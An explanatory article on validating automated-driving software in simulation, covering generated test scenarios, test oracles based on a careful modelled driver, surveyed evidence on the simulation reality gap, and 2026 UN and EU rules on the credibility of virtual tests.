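In *Towards World Model-based Test Generation in Autonomous Systems*, Andrews, Abdelgawad and Gario generate test situations from a model of the car's surroundings, so that nobody has to think of each one, such as a cut-in, by hand. They divide a highway into sections, such as bridges and ramps, and model each thing the car must respond to as a small state machine. Their entrance ramp has five state machines, for a traffic light, the lane markings, a speed-limit sign, a passenger car and a car in an emergency. The light changes every 30 seconds, and the two cars react to the light and to each other.

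The method builds tests in four steps:

1. For each machine, find short paths that together cover its transitions. The light has 2 such paths, the markings 4, the sign 2, the passenger car 5 and the emergency car 6.
2. Find chains of machines that influence one another. In one chain, the light affects the passenger car, which affects the emergency car. The ramp has six chains.
3. Combine one path from each machine in a chain. The example chain has 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 combinations, and all six chains have 186.
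4. Choose the order in which the steps happen. Three paths with 3, 2 and 3 states can interleave in 8!/(3! × 2! × 3!) = 560 ways.

Listing every order gives 60,480 tests for the example chain. The paper reports 241,920 for the whole ramp, exactly four times as many, although its formula and its list of paths give 82,556. Both totals are impractical, so Andrews and colleagues instead count the ways of selecting at most one path per machine, ignoring order, which leaves 350 tests. This smaller set can miss faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order, like the one that stopped the Remote Agent.

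The 350 tests are functional scenarios, which don't specify speeds or distances. One might be "the light turns green, the passenger car starts to turn, and the emergency car slows and stops". An engineer would have to add parameters and discard sequences that cannot happen. The model leaves out pedestrians. The paper covers only test generation, so it does not show how many faults the tests would find.

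Engineers can also take scenarios from real traffic. Of the 235 studies in the October survey, 73 reconstructed scenarios from real-world data, including crash reports, and 63 replayed recordings. In a plain replay, however, the other cars cannot react when the automated car drives differently from the car that made the recording.

### A model of required behaviour as the judge

When there are thousands of tests, a program has to check which ones the car passed. Andrews and colleagues describe an earlier study that ran a simulated robot through 500 random situations and found faults, but an engineer had to examine the accidents. They also describe a study that included unsafe and illegal states in the model of the surroundings, so that a tool could derive the test verdicts automatically.

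A "no collisions" requirement can raise false alarms. If another car cuts in 5 m ahead of an automated car and is 8 m/s slower, the gap closes by 5.33 m even if the automated car brakes instantly at 6 m/s², so no automated car could avoid the collision by braking.

A better judge compares the car with a modelled driver who is competent and careful. Suppose this driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At the same closing speed, the driver needs 11.33 m to avoid a collision. An automated car that collides after a cut-in at 15 m fails, while a collision after a cut-in at 10 m does not count against it. The verdict depends heavily on the reaction time. A modelled driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 17.33 m, so the judge would pass the car that collided at 15 m and miss a fault.

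Regulators can demand more of automated cars at low speeds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The car must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of driving. This effectively limits its speed where it cannot see far ahead. For example, if a person could step out 5 m ahead, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² must drive no faster than about 19 km/h.

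The regulation describes the tests in words, with a few ranges. For example, the tester puts an object behind a curve, or within 1 m of the point where a ramp reaches a constant slope. The car must stop, then drive on once the tester removes the object. The approval authority sets the exact criteria for passing, but the manufacturer specifies the object. The regulation defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so passing the test does not show that the car would stop for anyone smaller.

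### What researchers have measured about the reality gap

Even a perfect judge can assess only what happens in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications and divides a driving test into six components. For each component, the table shows how many studies checked their simulation against a real reference and how many left it out of the check. The remaining studies used a simulated or partly simulated reference.

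| Component | What it covers | Real reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and weather | 141 | 53 |
| Actors | Other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | 112 | 87 |
| Perception | Sensors and their readings | 112 | 88 |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | 67 | 144 |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the car's motion | 64 | 147 |
| Control | Onboard computer and driving software | 54 | 152 |

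"Real" includes recorded data, so these numbers overstate how often researchers drove a car. Even so, researchers checked the surroundings and sensors far more often than the car's own movement.

The cut-in example shows why simulating movement accurately matters. The car passed the test with 33 cm to spare at a closing speed of 8 m/s, so another 42 milliseconds of delay would cause a collision. A simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds could get this result wrong through rounding alone, whereas more realistic raindrops on the windscreen might not change the car's behaviour.

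The choice of measurements has the same bias. In the survey, 107 studies compared sensor data or perception results, and 96 compared the car's behaviour or path. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 of those reported how often the car passed or how often the automated system disengaged. Some studies combined several kinds of measurement, but it is unclear from the survey how many traced a difference in the sensor data through the car's behaviour to a changed verdict. Most of the work would also be hard to repeat, because 188 studies reported no public code, data or other material.

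### Fidelity and robustness

The survey distinguishes fidelity from robustness. Fidelity is how accurately a model represents chosen properties of the real system, while robustness is how well a system maintains its behaviour when conditions change. A driving test requires fidelity in the simulator and robustness in the car.

A robust car can make an inaccurate simulator seem accurate. If the automated car reacts early and keeps a margin of several metres, it passes the cut-in even when the simulated delay is wrong by a tenth of a second. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a control program can work in the real world without a perfect simulator, provided it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality.

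Engineers can test robustness only against changes that they simulate. If they vary the light and the road surface thoroughly but every simulated driver keeps a constant speed after cutting in, the tests would not show how the car responds when a driver cuts in and brakes. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually reduce people to simple agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. They also warn that a program trained in a simulator may exploit the simulator's errors, so its good results there can come from behaviour that fails in reality.

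They therefore distinguish the reality gap, which lies between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in results for one control program:

G = |J(simulation) − J(reality)|,

where J is the program's average score. A small performance gap is reassuring about the average but not about individual tests. Suppose engineers run the same 200 scenarios in a simulator and on a test track.

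| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 170 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 10 |

The car passes 90% of the tests both in simulation and on the track, so the performance gap is zero. But the simulator misses half of the 20 failures on the track, and half of the failures it reports are false alarms. The survey recommends that researchers publish the number of tests passed in both settings, failed in both, failed only on the track and failed only in simulation, because missed failures and false alarms have different consequences.

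The rate at which a simulator misses failures is especially hard to measure because measuring it requires real failures. If a simulator correctly predicted 59 track failures in a row, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such failures. If one track test in a hundred fails, collecting 59 failures would take about 5,900 tests.

### Different verdicts on the same tests

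The survey cites experiments in which different simulators gave conflicting results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only some of the simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle. Stocco and colleagues compared test drives of a small-scale car and its digital twin, a simulation built to match it. Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. A single simulator can also give different results when it repeats a test.

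In the drone tests described earlier, the result from each simulated setup differed from the real-flight result on four of the ten software changes. That rate doesn't apply to full-size cars, especially because the researchers chose the changes partly to produce different results across the setups.

A fair comparison between simulated and real-world tests requires running the same driving software in matching scenarios and evaluating the results with the same program. Even then, runs that start identically can drift apart. If the simulated car brakes slightly sooner than the real one, its camera records different images from then on, and the difference between the runs grows.

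Using several simulators helps only if their errors differ. If two simulators both model tyres as gripping a wet road as well as a dry one, they can give the same wrong verdict. Two methods in the survey, digital siblings and MultiSim, combine results from more than one simulator. The combined predictions from digital siblings were checked against a digital twin of a small-scale vehicle, which is itself a simulation.

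Sim2Val, another method in the survey, corrects an average instead of trusting single verdicts. It relies on a statistical technique called control variates. Suppose engineers measure how close the car comes to other vehicles in 50 track tests chosen at random from a large set of scenarios, and the average is 4.0 m. The simulator gives 4.6 m for the same 50 scenarios and 5.1 m for 10,000 scenarios from the set. The 50 were therefore slightly harder than usual, and the simplest correction is

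4.0 + (5.1 − 4.6) = 4.5 m.

The simulator's constant error of 0.6 m cancels out in the corrected average. If the simulated and real distances have a correlation of 0.9, this average is about as precise as one from five times as many track tests. More simulation alone would only have made the simulated average more precise, without removing the error. The sets that enclosed the laboratory robots' measurements give bounds on individual runs instead of estimating an average.

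### Simulators learned from recorded driving

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the equations of motion and artists draw the streets. A learned simulator, which machine-learning researchers call a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of real driving. (Andrews and colleagues use "world model" for their handwritten state machines.) The network receives recent sensor data and the automated car's latest steering and braking commands, then generates the next sensor data. The driving software responds to this generated data as if it came from real sensors, and the cycle repeats.

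Other learned methods replace only part of the simulator. In the survey, 41 studies created or altered sensor data or scenery, mostly with neural networks. Some made simulated camera images look more like photographs. Six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded scene so that a simulator can show it from new viewpoints. Other methods learn how drivers behave. Bergamini and colleagues, for example, trained simulated traffic on driving logs so that it reacts to the automated car.

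Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can add realism that is hard to program by hand, such as glare on a wet road or the way a driver hesitates before changing lanes. But a test is most informative when the automated car does something that no recorded driver did. Suppose that in the recorded cut-ins the driver behind always braked in time, and the automated car brakes half a second later. The network then has to generate the view from a position that no camera occupied, as well as the other driver's reaction. Because recordings contain few collisions, the network may have learned that the gap always opens again. It could then simulate the other car speeding away, and the automated car would pass a test that it should fail.

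An engineer watching the video might notice nothing wrong. In a conventional simulator, the engineer can look up the braking rate or the rule that the other car follows, but a learned simulator spreads this information across a network's many parameters. Comparing the generated sensor data can reveal some errors. If the camera image shows a car 15 m ahead and the laser readings put it at 12 m, at least one is wrong. But both can also show the same movement that no real driver would make.

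Eighteen studies in the survey scored how closely generated images or videos, taken as a group, resembled real ones. A good score does not establish that the driving software reacts the same way to both, because networks can process similar-looking real and artificial images differently. Human judgments that the traffic is realistic do not establish this either. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, one of the studies in the survey, used human preferences and real driving data to improve simulated traffic but remained within simulation.

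A few studies come closer to what a tester needs. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing* compared how a driving system behaved with real images, simulated images and images altered by a neural network. The developers of VISTA 2.0, a simulator built from recorded driving, also used a full-size vehicle. To compare verdicts, testers would also have to run the same scenario in the learned simulator and on a track. In October 2026 the survey still listed basic questions for researchers to test, including whether generated views from new positions are correct, whether other road users react properly and whether the different sensors agree.

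### What regulators require of virtual tests

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They may use simulation as part of the evidence, alongside track tests and road trials. They must ensure that every test environment, including virtual tools, meets strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

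Draft Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued the legal notice. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that have opted out. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also calls for simulation, track tests and road tests.

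The regulation prescribes few fixed tests. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument that the car is safe) and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. Credibility therefore matters more, because the manufacturer has to justify both the choice of scenarios and the simulator.

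According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, the UN's earlier guidelines on assessing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions of that comparison. Suppose a manufacturer has compared simulated and real cut-ins only on dry roads, with gaps of at least 20 m. To justify simulating a cut-in with a 15 m gap on a wet road, which is outside both limits, the manufacturer would need more track tests or a good argument that its tyre and sensor models are still accurate in those conditions.

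A simulation that is credible for one purpose is not necessarily credible for others. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, accepts some virtual tests after checking the models and verifying results with physical tests. Its procedure allows the simulation to use idealised perception, so the simulated car can receive another car's exact position. Such a test can show how well the car brakes when another car cuts in, but it cannot show that the sensors lose track of cars 10 to 20 m ahead.

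The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules. These originally limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year, but the March 2026 amendment lifted that limit for automated valet parking. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on assessing the credibility of virtual tests. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also have an annex on this.

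Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), approval authorities may use simulation to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but these tests should stay within what the simulator can represent. This limit could exclude the unusual situations that an assessor most wants to try, which would then have to be tested on a track.

Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop considered a proposal from the United Kingdom and the European Commission based on Regulation No. 185. The participants had not yet agreed on the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty or the size of the safety margins, and they proposed another workshop for January. In the wet-road cut-in, the automated car came within 33 cm of the other car, so it would fail if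 the authority required a margin of half a metre to allow for the simulator's errors.
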